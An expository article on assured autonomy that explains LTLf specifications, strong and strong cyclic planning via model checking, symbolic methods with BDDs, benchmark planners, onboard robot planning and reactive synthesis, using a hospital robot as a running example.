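# Assured autonomy: AI agents that plan their own actions under formal guarantees

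## What is assured autonomy, and what exactly is guaranteed?

Assured autonomy is a field of computer science that aims to build agents (robots, vehicles, software programs) that decide for themselves how to act and come with a mathematical guarantee about what they will do. It combines two older fields, planning and formal methods. Planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that finds actions leading to a goal. Formal methods use logic and proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Zhu's *On the Power of LTLf in Assured Autonomy* describes the aim as agents that work out how to act, under formal guarantees, in an environment that is changing, incompletely known and unpredictable. Engineers also use the name more broadly, for gathering evidence that an autonomous machine is safe enough to use.

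Most machines follow rules written in advance, and sooner or later they meet a situation the rules don't cover. Giuseppe De Giacomo, a computer scientist at Oxford, led a European project called WhiteMech whose goal was machines that program themselves. In CORDIS's *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, an article from the EU's research-results service, he argues that having engineers list every adaptation a machine might need is often too costly and error-prone. The project's official description, CORDIS's *Studying self-programmable AI devices*, says that self-programming "carries significant risks". Nobody can review a program before the machine has written it, so designers can trust the program only if they can trust the method that produces it.

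### Autonomy and deliberation

Dennis and Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, define autonomy as a system's ability to make its own decisions and act on them without direct human intervention. They distinguish autonomy from adaptation, though they admit the line is often hard to draw. A legged robot that takes shorter steps on ice is adapting, and they would not call it autonomous unless it could also leave its straight path to look at something of interest. Autonomy also comes in degrees. On PACT, an aerospace scale that they reproduce, a level 0 system leaves the whole task to a person, a level 4b system acts unless a person objects, and a level 5b system does everything alone.

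A machine can be autonomous without deliberating. *Automated Planning and Acting*, by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, defines deliberation as the reasoning by which an agent decides which actions to undertake, and how to perform them, to reach an objective. A vending machine or a driverless train runs without an operator, but its designer did the deliberating beforehand and arranged the surroundings so that only foreseen variations occur. When something else happens, the machine fails and a person takes over. Rescue robots and satellites face tasks and surroundings too varied to foresee, so they have to do some deliberating themselves. Assured autonomy is about machines of this sort.

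### Planning, and a robot in a hospital

Planning is the most studied form of deliberation. In *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau (2025) reduces it to using a model to predict what each action will do and searching through the predicted states for a way to the goal. The model describes the effects of an action such as "open the door", but not how the gripper turns the handle.

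The running example is a hospital robot that must get from a depot to a ward. It can take a lift, which either brings it to the ward or leaves it stuck for good. It can also try a door, which sometimes opens onto a corridor.

| Where the robot is | What it can do | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Take the lift | It arrives at the ward, or it is stuck for good |
| Depot | Try the door | It is still at the depot, or it is in the corridor |
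| Corridor | Drive | It arrives at the ward |

Once the robot is at the ward or in the stuck lift, none of its actions change its state. The table is a complete planning domain, a model that lists the states, the actions available in each, and the possible outcomes of every action. It contains no probabilities, so it shows that the lift may jam but not how often.

The environment is everything outside the agent that can respond to its actions, here the lift and the door. Researchers treat it as a player in a game, whose moves the agent does not choose. Under this convention, a guarantee must hold whichever outcome occurs, even if the worst one for the agent occurs every time.

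### Formal methods

Engineers normally gain confidence in a machine by testing it, but tests can miss faults. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a self-driving car with three simple parts: a planner that drew the path, a safety system that braked hard when the car strayed from the path and came too near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. Suppose the car must make a tight turn into traffic while facing a concrete barrier. It starts slowly, so the steering limit keeps it from following the curve and it heads for the barrier. The safety system brakes, the lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The fault appears only in a particular combination of circumstances, which a test driver may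 never produce.

Formal methods replace the sample of trials with a proof about all possible runs. The proof requires a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a specification, which is a requirement written mathematically and precisely enough that any execution either meets it or does not. The best-known technique is model checking, in which a program automatically and exhaustively tests whether all executions of the model meet the specification. If one does not, the program prints it as a counterexample. For example, if a robot's rule is "take the lift" and its specification is to reach the ward, the counterexample is an execution that starts in the state "depot" and ends in the state "stuck", with no states between them.

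### Writing the task down

The specification needs a language. The usual one in this field is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, where a trace is the sequence of states that an execution passes through. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out its properties and drew attention to how far it differs from its parent, LTL, whose traces never end. Three requirements for the hospital robot look like this:

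- The robot eventually reaches the ward: ◇ward
- The robot is never stuck: □¬stuck
- The robot stays out of the ward until it has reached the corridor: (¬ward) U corridor

The words "depot", "corridor", "ward" and "stuck" are atomic propositions, plain facts that are true or false in each state. The full grammar is short:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ○φ | φ₁ U φ₂

Here p is any atomic proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula ○φ ("next") holds at an instant if there is a following instant and φ holds there. The formula φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") holds at instant i if φ₂ holds at some instant j, from i through the end of the trace, and φ₁ holds at every instant from i up to but not including j. This requires φ₂ to hold at some point, which the English word "until" does not. The formula ◇φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and □φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬◇¬φ, which means that φ never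 fails. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first instant.

The trace (depot, depot, corridor, ward), in which the robot fails once at the door and then gets through, satisfies all three requirements. The trace (depot, ward), in which the robot gets a lucky ride in the lift, satisfies the first two but breaks the third, because the robot reaches the ward without having visited the corridor. The trace (depot, stuck) breaks all three.

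Computer scientists designed LTL for programs that run indefinitely. Zhu explains that the finite version, LTLf, suits agents better because they finish one task and go on to another. But the change alters what some formulas mean. In LTL, □◇ward means that the robot visits the ward again and again for ever, and ◇□ward means that it eventually settles there permanently. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace both formulas mean only that the robot is in the ward at the last instant. A designer who copies a patrol requirement from an LTL textbook into an LTLf tool will get a robot that ends its run in the right place but is not required to patrol.

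### The problem that joins the two subjects

The central problem of assured autonomy is to find a strategy whose every execution in a given model of the environment meets a given specification.

The exact definitions appear in De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*. They split each step into an action by the agent and a reaction by the environment, and the state, action and reaction together fix the next state. For the lift the possible reactions are "runs" and "jams", so all the uncertainty in the model sits in the choice of reaction. An agent strategy σ is a rule that takes the sequence of states so far and returns the next action, or returns nothing, which means that the agent stops. (A policy is the simpler kind of strategy that looks only at the current state.) An environment strategy γ takes the sequence of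 actions so far and returns a reaction. Any such pair produces exactly one execution, written Play(σ, γ). Then:

σ is winning for φ if, for every γ, Play(σ, γ) is finite and satisfies φ.

In this literature, a "guarantee" must hold for every γ. The execution must also be finite, since an agent that loops forever has not done its task.

In the corridor, the robot has a winning strategy for ◇ward: drive, then stop. At the depot it has none, because the lift may jam and the door may stay shut however many times the robot tries it. A robot that keeps trying the door fails only if the door never opens, but that one possibility is enough to stop the plan from being a winning strategy. Most people would still regard "keep trying the door" as a perfectly good plan, and clearly a better one than taking the lift, but the definition of winning does not distinguish between them. Much of the later research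 in the field aims to state precisely why the door is better while still proving guarantees.

Formal-methods researchers and planning researchers reached this problem separately. The first group called it reactive synthesis, while the second studied strong planning, the search for plans that reach the goal whatever the outcomes of their actions. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, a 2026 conference paper by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, treats reactive synthesis as essentially a variant of strong planning with goals that extend over time.

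### Checking an agent and constructing one

Model checking starts with an existing agent. A programmer writes the robot's rule, and the checker finds the run that ends in the stuck lift. The programmer changes the rule to use the door, the checker finds the run in which the robot stays at the depot for ever, and so on. Synthesis automatically constructs a strategy that meets the specification whatever the environment does, so the programmer has no draft to correct. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) explain that the designer describes what the agent should achieve and the synthesis process determines how.

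The two methods also differ in what a negative result shows. A counterexample from a model checker shows that one particular agent fails. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a negative result from synthesis as evidence that no suitable strategy exists, which is a much stronger finding. For the robot at the depot, it would mean that the hospital needs to fix the door, because better programming wouldn't help. Cao and colleagues see a drawback in this, because when a specification is unrealisable (no strategy can ensure it), ordinary synthesis gives the designer no strategy at all, not even a sensible one.

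Synthesis is the more ambitious of the two, and it seems more natural for agents that deliberate. WhiteMech planned to run it during operation, so that a machine facing an exceptional situation would compute a reaction along with its proof of correctness. No programmer is present at that moment for repeated checking and repair.

### Three things that can each spoil a guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind is a proof that a particular strategy meets a particular specification in a particular model. The proof does not improve the strategy, the specification or the model.

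Provable guarantees concern the model and not the actual system, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out. If the table above had left out the possibility that the door stays shut, "try the door, then drive" would be a winning strategy for ◇ward in the shortened model. The proof would contain no error, but it would be useless in a hospital where the door sticks. Nau adds that people write and maintain many of these models by hand, which makes them laborious to debug and sensitive to the assumptions first built into them.

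A specification can also be wrong in less obvious ways. If the hospital asks only for □¬stuck, a robot that switches itself off at the depot meets the specification. Dennis and Fisher distinguish verification, which compares a product with its specification, from validation, which asks whether the product meets the real need. A formal guarantee is a very strong form of verification, but it does not provide validation. Even carefully written requirements can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found an example in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a double white line. A self-driving car that comes up behind a badly parked van on a road with such a line may have to break one of these rules. Writing both rules in logic is useful even without a proof, because it reveals the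 conflict during design.

The proof covers only the strategy that the computer produced. If a technician adds a rule that sends the robot to the lift after ten failed tries at the door, the robot is running a new strategy that nobody has proved anything about. The machine must also be able to carry out the strategy. In the example of the car with limited steering, the planner drew a path that the wheels could not follow. The error could equally be in the model, which described a car that steers better than the real one, and in practice it is often hard to tell which is at fault.

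### The other use of the name

Engineers and regulators are mainly concerned with the failures just described. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series held for the American computing-research community, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) define their subject as "understanding and mitigating risks of operating autonomous systems in our society". This covers security, certification, privacy and law as well as proof. They insist that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, including its assumptions about the surroundings and possible faults, and that nobody can settle it permanently. DARPA, the US defence research agency, likewise sought assurance that continues during operation in its own *Assured Autonomy* programme, for machines with learned components.

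Assurance in this sense means justified confidence, according to *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025). Engineers set out the grounds for that confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence of any kind. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, using neural networks to interpret its sonar. Its developers combined verification of those networks with simulation, runtime checks and a structured safety argument. Synthesis alone could not have covered that vehicle, because no LTLf formula defines what a pipe looks like on sonar.

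In the work of De Giacomo, Vardi, Zhu and their colleagues, a claim of assurance is a theorem that holds without exception within its model and guarantees nothing outside it. In the engineering literature, it is a judgement about a physical machine in a particular place, and new evidence can overturn it. The two are compatible, and Farrell and colleagues list synthesis among the techniques an engineer might choose, alongside model checking, theorem proving and testing. They still consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unsolved problem. One of their cases, a robot arm for catching space debris, had 20 formal requirements. Its developers used both proof and runtime monitors, and the monitors detected the faults they had deliberately injected. Experiments with the physical arm still exposed gaps in requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

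## How can a model checker be used to find plans?

The simplest way to get a plan from a model checker is to give it a requirement that the designer hopes is false. For the hospital robot, this could be □¬ward, "the robot never reaches the ward". The checker searches the model for an execution that breaks the requirement, finds one that goes from the depot to the ward by lift, and prints it as a counterexample. The steps in this counterexample are a plan for reaching the ward.

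The trick works when every action has exactly one outcome, as classical planners assume. It gives a bad plan in the hospital, because the lift may jam and the counterexample records only a run in which it doesn't. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998), in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, argued that most real domains are like the hospital, because an agent may not know the full state of the world, it cannot foresee every effect of its actions, and its surroundings change unpredictably. They considered automatic planning in such domains an open problem.

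Their research group in Trento, Italy, had started on it a year earlier. In *Planning via Model Checking*, Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Traverso (1997) described planning problems in AR, a language that allows actions with several outcomes, and solved them with techniques that engineers already used to check hardware and software. Their procedure always ends, returning an optimal solution if one exists and failure otherwise. They built it into a program called MBP, the Model Based Planner. By 2000, Giunchiglia and Traverso had written an introduction to the approach, *Planning as Model Checking*.

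### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Once actions have several outcomes, "a plan that reaches the goal" can mean different things. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, brought the group's work together around three definitions:

- A weak plan reaches the goal in at least one execution.
- A strong plan reaches the goal in every execution, within a bounded number of steps.
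- A strong cyclic plan may go round in loops, but from every state it can lead to, some continuation still reaches the goal.

Taking the lift is a weak plan. Trying the door until it opens and then driving down the corridor is a strong cyclic plan, because each failure leaves the robot at the depot with the same chance of getting through. It isn't a strong plan, because nothing limits the number of failures. Helmert and Nebel (2007) note in their lectures *Principles of AI Planning* that a strong plan is a winning strategy.

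A strong cyclic plan depends on an environment assumption, a stated limit on how the environment may behave. The assumption here is fairness, which means that if the robot keeps trying an action in the same state forever, each possible outcome eventually occurs. *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) makes this condition explicit. A door that sometimes sticks is fair in this sense, but a locked door is not. Fairness does not help the lift plan, because a robot in a jammed lift cannot ride again. The definition of winning could not express this difference between the door and the lift.

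A plan also has to cover every state it may lead to. In an example from *Planning Based on Model Checking* (Nau, 2012), a robot must travel from location 1 to location 4, but its move from location 2 to location 3 sometimes ends at location 5 instead. A policy with instructions only for locations 1, 2 and 3 is weak, but adding an instruction for location 5 makes it strong.

### Searching backwards for a strong plan

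The algorithms work with sets of states, starting from the goal, and their basic operation is the preimage. Write succ(s, a) for the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. For any set of states S, Nau defines:

weak preimage of S = all pairs (s, a) with succ(s, a) ∩ S ≠ ∅

strong preimage of S = all pairs (s, a) with succ(s, a) ≠ ∅ and succ(s, a) ⊆ S

A state-action pair is in the weak preimage of S if the action can lead from that state into S, and in the strong preimage if it always does. If S contains only the ward, and we ignore actions at the ward itself, the weak preimage contains "drive" in the corridor and "take the lift" at the depot. The strong preimage contains only "drive" in the corridor.

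The search for a strong plan then runs as follows:

1. Start with a solved set that contains only the goal states.
2. Compute the strong preimage of the solved set.
3. Discard every pair whose state is already in the solved set.
4. Add the remaining pairs to the plan, and their states to the solved set.
5. If the solved set contains the start state, stop with success. If the round added nothing, stop with failure. Otherwise return to step 2.

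If a state enters the plan with several actions, the algorithm keeps any one of them. Because of step 3, every action in the plan leads only to states that the search solved in an earlier round. The robot therefore gets at least one round closer to the goal with each action and cannot go in circles.

For the hospital robot, the solved set begins as {ward}, and the first round adds the corridor. In the second round, both actions available at the depot fail the test. Taking the door may leave the robot at the depot, which is not in the solved set, and taking the lift may leave it stuck. The round adds nothing, so the search stops at {ward, corridor} and reports that no strong plan exists from the depot. A set that another round would not change is called a fixpoint. This fixpoint is the robot's winning region, the set of states from which it can guarantee success.

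Suppose the hospital builds a ramp that always takes the robot from the depot to the ward. The strong preimage of {ward} then contains "take the ramp" at the depot, and the search succeeds in the first round. Retrying the door is still a strong cyclic plan, so a designer who prefers the ramp should ask for a strong plan first.

To find a weak plan, the algorithm uses the weak preimage in step 2 and is otherwise unchanged. Without the ramp, it reaches the depot in one round and returns "take the lift". It selects the lift over the door because a lucky lift ride takes one step and a lucky try at the door takes two. It finds the shortest lucky run, regardless of what happens if the robot is unlucky.

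### Pruning to a strong cyclic plan

The procedure for strong cyclic plans begins with every possible action and deletes the bad ones. In Nau's version it has these steps:

1. Put every available pair of a state and an action into the policy.
2. Delete any pair that may lead to a state that is neither a goal nor has an action left in the policy.
3. Delete all pairs for states from which the remaining actions cannot reach the goal even with luck. (Repeated weak preimages, starting from the goal, find the states to keep.)
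4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither deletes anything. If the policy that is left doesn't solve the problem from the start state, return failure.
5. Delete pairs that make no progress towards the goal, and keep one action for each state.

On the original hospital model, without the ramp, the pruning goes like this:

| Pass | What the procedure deletes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| First | Every action in the stuck lift | None of them can lead to the ward |
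| Second | "Take the lift" at the depot | It may lead to the stuck lift, which now has no actions |
| Third | Nothing | The policy is stable |

What remains is "try the door" at the depot and "drive" in the corridor.

Without step 5, the procedure would be wrong. Suppose the robot could also wait at the depot. The earlier steps would keep this action, because the robot could still reach the ward through the door after waiting. If the procedure then picked "wait" as its single action for the depot, the robot would stay there for ever. Step 5 prevents this by searching backward from the goal, which removes the waiting action because it never brings the robot nearer.

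### What the proofs establish

Cimatti and colleagues proved in 2003 that their algorithms for all three kinds of plan are correct (or sound) and complete. An algorithm is correct if any plan it returns is of the kind requested, and complete if it finds such a plan whenever one exists. For strong cyclic plans, Traverso, Daniele and Vardi had already shown in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999) that a procedure based on model checking returns a plan whenever there is one and otherwise ends with failure.

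The strong search always terminates, because the model has finitely many states and each round either adds at least one to the solved set or ends the search. It is also complete. Suppose the search stops before it reaches the start state. Then every action available outside the solved set has at least one outcome that is also outside it, since otherwise the search would have added that state. If such an outcome occurs every time, the agent never reaches the goal. In the hospital, this happens if the lift jams or the door stays shut at every attempt. Failure therefore proves that no strong plan exists, even one that uses a memory of past events, and the solved set is the evidence.

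These guarantees apply to the answer and put no practical limit on the time needed to find it. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) note in *FONDANT* that strong planning is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. The problem is so hard in practice because a short description can produce an enormous number of states. Thirty doors, each open or shut, have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion.

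### Handling a billion states without listing them

Symbolic model checking deals with this by storing a set of states as a logical formula. The formula "door 7 is open" is true in more than 536 million of the billion states, and a computer can store it in a few bytes. MBP stores its formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs).

A BDD is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about a state, ending in "in the set" or "not in the set". The questions come in the same order on every path. The diagram leaves out questions whose answer makes no difference, and identical parts appear only once. The sets "door 7 is open" and "an odd number of doors is open" each contain more than 536 million states. The first needs a single question. The second needs only 59, even though every door matters to it. Each door after the first needs just two copies of its question, one for when the number of open doors so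 far is odd and one for when it is even.

The planner can compute preimages directly on the diagrams. Let x describe the current state and x′ the next one, let Rₐ(x, x′) be true when action a may lead from x to x′, and let S(x′) be true when x′ is in the set S. Then action a belongs to the preimage of S at exactly those states x for which these formulas hold:

weak: ∃x′ (Rₐ(x, x′) ∧ S(x′))

strong: ∃x′ Rₐ(x, x′) ∧ ∀x′ (Rₐ(x, x′) → S(x′))

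Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all" and → means "implies". One such computation handles all the states together. Checking for a fixpoint is also quick, because two sets are equal exactly when their diagrams are identical.

Some sets of states have no small BDD, and others have one only if the questions come in a good order. For example, a building might have 15 doors on one floor and 15 on the floor above, and the set might contain every state in which each lower door matches the one above it. The diagram needs only 45 questions if they go pair by pair, but more than 32,000 if they cover the whole lower floor first, because it then has to keep track of every combination on that floor. Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Roveri (1998), in *Abstraction in Planning via Model Checking*, warned of state explosion in very large domains and borrowed simplification methods from classical planning to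 reduce it. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs?*, avoided the large amounts of memory that the diagrams can need by replacing them with programs that search for a solution to a logical formula.

### How MBP performed, and what overtook it

MBP grew into a general tool. In *MBP*, Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues describe a system that also plans for agents with a partial view of the world and for goals that extend over time, and that can check and simulate existing plans. After extensive experiments for the 2003 paper, Cimatti and colleagues concluded that MBP compared well with the leading planners of the time, both in speed and in the range of problems it could express. In *Controlled Search over Compact State Representations, in Nondeterministic Planning Domains and Beyond*, Kuter and Nau (2006) still counted MBP among the most efficient planners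 for nondeterministic domains, along with ND-SHOP2, which narrows its search by breaking tasks into smaller ones. Each of the two was exponentially faster than the other in some environments.

That position did not last. GAMER, another planner based on BDDs, won the relevant track of the 2008 international planning competition, and *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) describes it as much more efficient than MBP. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) reports that the planners that handled large problems best by 2018 used a different method. These planners call a fast classical planner repeatedly and combine its plans into a strong cyclic plan.

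The classical planner treats each outcome as a separate action that the robot can choose, so "the lift runs" and "the lift jams" become two actions. It first plans a successful lift ride. The outer program then runs the classical planner from the state where the lift has jammed, and the planner finds no route from there to the ward. The outer program records that the robot must not take the lift at the depot, and starts again. This time the classical planner produces a plan in which the robot opens the door and drives. If the door stays shut, the robot is still at the depot, for which the plan already has an instruction. Every outcome now has an instruction, so the plan is strong cyclic. The program never computes the set of all states from which the robot can succeed, which saves a great deal of computation on large problems.

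PR2, which Muise and colleagues built in this way, is the strongest planner in this line. They compared it with four other planners on 800 problems from 18 domains, allowing an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory for each problem. Because the domains differ greatly in size, they scored each planner by adding up the fraction of problems it solved in each domain, for a maximum of 18. PR2 scored 17.75. Its predecessor, PRP, came second with 13.65, and the others scored between 8.23 and 11.34. The comparison didn't include MBP, so it doesn't measure how far MBP has fallen behind.

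For strong plans, however, a fixpoint search has solved more problems than PR2. FONDANT, the 2026 planner by Aminof and colleagues, uses this search but replaces BDDs with a simpler representation. In its input language, actions and goals can require facts to be true but never require them to be false. A state with extra true facts is therefore at least as good as the same state without them, so the planner can describe a whole winning region by its smallest states. In a test on 213 problems that have a strong plan, with a half-hour limit for each, FONDANT solved them all and needed at most 12.2 seconds per problem. PR2 solved 204, and Geffner and Geffner's planner, FOND-SAT, solved 162, but PR2 was quicker than FONDANT on most of the small problems.

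FONDANT is also better at proving that a problem has no strong plan. It did so in under four seconds on each of nine such problems, while FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine. PR2 either ran out of time or established only that no plan existed below a certain size. A designer deciding whether to build a ramp needs a proof that rules out plans of every size.

In two of the eight test domains, some actions could fail and change nothing, as when a driver tries to change a tyre and doesn't manage it. With those outcomes included, none of the problems in one domain had a strong plan, and only 3 of 15 did in the other. Aminof and colleagues removed the outcomes for every planner so that there would be something to compare. Strong plans seem to be scarce wherever actions can fail and change nothing, which probably includes most work with physical machines. Strong cyclic plans are usually the realistic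 goal there.

### Model checkers on robots and vehicles

Planning on board a moving machine is harder than solving benchmark problems on a desktop computer, because time and memory are short and the model must change as events unfold. Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *GRAVITAS*, tried onboard planning for the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle that surveys areas of seabed with little contact with its operators. They described the mission as a hierarchy of tasks and gave it to the model checker PAT, which searches for an execution that meets the mission's goal using the least energy and outputs it as the plan.

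The planner was timed on the same kind of embedded chip as the vehicle uses. In a coarse version of the problem, PAT chose only the order in which to visit the survey areas. In a detailed version, it also chose where to enter and leave each area.

| Survey areas | Time for the order alone | Time with entry and exit points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 s | 0.14 s |
| 3 | 0.01 s | 3.20 s |
| 4 | 0.03 s | 40.26 s |
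| 5 | 0.16 s | 290.70 s |

The largest case used nearly 800 megabytes of memory. At its cruising speed of 5.4 km/h, the vehicle would travel more than 400 metres before that plan was ready. Bride and colleagues judged the detailed version practical only for fewer than three areas, and considered planning by model checking alone currently intractable. They proposed using the checker for the critical high-level decisions and leaving the detailed route to other software.

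They also used PAT to prove that the planning model never generates a plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery, or surfaces close to a hostile vessel. The battery proof depends heavily on the model's energy figures. In a simulated mission with three survey areas, the first survey used 23,284 units of energy instead of the predicted 14,400 because of a random current, which the proof had not covered. The vehicle coped because the system detected the difference, raised its estimates and computed a new plan that dropped one area. Each round of planning took about a second. The plan was a single sequence of steps that didn't provide for other outcomes, so in the terms used above it was weak unless everything happened as predicted.

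Rong Gu's doctoral thesis at Mälardalen University in Sweden, *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2022), divides the problem differently, into two layers. One plans missions around things that don't change, such as fixed obstacles and known tasks. The other handles movement and unpredictable things such as pedestrians, and Gu verified its collision avoidance separately. To plan missions, he used UPPAAL, a family of model checkers for systems with clocks. Its exhaustive search is sound and complete, but it cannot handle large numbers of vehicles. A second method uses machine learning to plan for more vehicles. It is still sound, but it may miss a plan that exists. Gu tried both methods on an industrial case, an autonomous quarry, and found that each had strengths and weaknesses that depended on the type of environment.

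Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, put a model checker inside a robot's control loop. Earlier researchers had connected SPIN, a standard model checker, to a simulated car that had to overtake in heavy traffic. The checking took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages brought the total delay to about 3 seconds. Chandler and colleagues therefore wrote a very small checker directly into the code of a wheeled robot that runs on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with one gigabyte of memory. The robot's laser scanner takes about five readings a second, so a 3-second delay would have made each plan about fifteen readings out of date.

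The model is tiny because it describes only the robot's immediate surroundings when an obstacle appears. The robot can drive straight or turn 90 degrees to either side, and its plans have two to four steps, so the possible manoeuvres form a small tree. The checker receives the negation of what the robot needs, and the counterexample it finds is the plan, as with □¬ward. In the experiments, this robot did significantly better than one that reacts to a single obstacle at a time, which can get trapped in a corner, turning back and forth between two walls.

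A counterexample is enough here because Chandler and colleagues' assumptions leave each manoeuvre with only one outcome. They assume that nothing else moves, that the wheels carry out commands within a set tolerance, and that the scanner's errors stay within known bounds. People walking in a hospital corridor would break the first assumption. The robot also has no destination, and its planner only gets it past the next obstacle.

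## How is a strategy computed from a task written in temporal logic?

The planners described so far can return any route that reaches a goal state. Hospital staff usually have requirements for the route as well. For example, they may want the robot to reach the ward without driving down a corridor that someone is mopping. This requirement applies to the whole trace, so expressing it takes a temporal formula.

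Logicians asked how to compute a program from such a formula long before planning researchers did. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the question to Alonzo Church, who wrote his specifications in a more general logic. Others solved his problem in the 1960s, but their algorithms were so slow that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds their running time. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner posed the problem for LTL, and their version became the standard form of reactive synthesis. In an endless series of steps, the environment sets the input variables and the program sets the output variables. The program must satisfy the formula whatever the inputs are. A specification is realisable if some program can do this.

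### Why infinite traces are hard to work with

Reactive synthesis normally translates the task into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one instant at a time and either accepts or rejects it. The automaton then serves as the board for a game between the agent and the environment. It must be deterministic, meaning that the current state and the current instant fix the next state. A nondeterministic automaton is often much smaller, but it may have several possible next states, and it accepts a trace if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. This makes it poorly suited to the game, because the right choice may depend on what the environment does later, which the agent can't know yet.

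For finite traces, the subset construction turns a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one. The new automaton tracks every state the original could be in and accepts if that set contains an accepting state when the trace ends. Infinite traces have no end, so they are often judged by the Büchi condition, which accepts a run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The subset construction can give wrong answers under this condition.

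On an infinite trace, ◇□ward means that the robot eventually settles in the ward for good. A small nondeterministic automaton for this formula has the states "not settled" and "settled for good", and it may jump to the second whenever the robot is in the ward. If the robot then leaves, that run ends. If the robot is in the ward at every other instant, every run that jumps ends one step later, so the automaton correctly rejects the trace. But the subset construction tracks only the set of possible states, which contains "settled for good" infinitely often, so it accepts the trace even though the robot never settles. A correct determinization has to record which runs continue, and it is much more complicated. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, call this step a "notorious computational bottleneck".

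One way around it is to restrict the formulas. Engineers have had success with GR(1), a fragment of LTL with simpler games. Another is to consider only finite traces, as in LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi set out the properties of LTLf in 2013 and solved its synthesis problem in 2015. In *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (2025), Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues count GR(1) and LTLf as the two main success stories of reactive synthesis so far. In the abstract of his 2024 talk *From Infinite to Finite Traces and Back*, De Giacomo attributes the scalability of finite-trace logics to their automata. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA), and the subset construction is enough to produce it.

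### From formula to automaton

*Reactive Synthesis using MTBDDs*, by Duret-Lutz, Fried and colleagues, describes the textbook method, which converts the formula into a DFA, turns the DFA into a game, and solves the game to get a controller. A task small enough to work by hand shows each step.

A robot stands at the entrance to a corridor. At each step the environment first sets c, which is true while someone is cleaning the corridor. The robot sees c and then enters the corridor (e), takes a ramp instead (r), or waits. It must eventually do one or the other, and it must never enter during cleaning:

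◇(e ∨ r) ∧ □¬(e ∧ c)

The DFA for this formula needs three states. "Waiting" is the start state, and "done" is the only accepting state.

| Current state | Robot waits | Robot takes the ramp | Robot enters, corridor free | Robot enters during cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Done | Done | Failed |
| Done | Done | Done | Done | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

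A trace satisfies the formula exactly when it leaves the automaton in "done". If the robot waits through two steps of cleaning and then enters a free corridor, the automaton stays in "waiting" for two steps and then moves to "done". The second row includes a transition to failure because a robot that has taken the ramp could still come back and drive through the corridor during mopping. This isn't a problem for synthesis, because the agent decides when to stop and can do so as soon as the automaton reaches an accepting state.

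### Solving the game

The formula is no longer needed, and the remaining problem is a reachability game. In each round, the environment picks c, the robot picks its move, and the automaton changes state. The robot wins if the automaton ever reaches "done".

The solution works backwards from the accepting states, as the search for strong plans does, with a preimage suited to the game. Let δ(q, x, y) be the state that follows q when the environment chooses x and the agent chooses y. The controllable preimage of a set S contains the states from which the agent can force the game into S in one step:

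CPre(S) = {q : for every x there is a y such that δ(q, x, y) ∈ S}

Starting with the set F of accepting states, the algorithm adds controllable preimages until nothing changes:

W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ CPre(Wᵢ)

This process stops at the winning region, the smallest fixpoint that contains F, written μX. F ∪ CPre(X).

For the corridor, W₀ = {done}. The next set is W₁ = {done, waiting}, because from "waiting" the robot can reach "done" by taking the ramp if c is true and by entering if c is false. "Failed" can never be added, because every move from it leads back to it. The next round adds nothing, so W₁ is the winning region. It contains the start state, so the task is realisable.

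The strategy comes from the same calculation. For each state that joined the set, and each choice by the environment, the algorithm keeps a move that leads into the previous set:

- If c is true, take the ramp.
- If c is false, enter.
- Once the automaton is in "done", stop.

As with strong plans, the number of rounds limits the number of steps the agent needs. Here it needs one.

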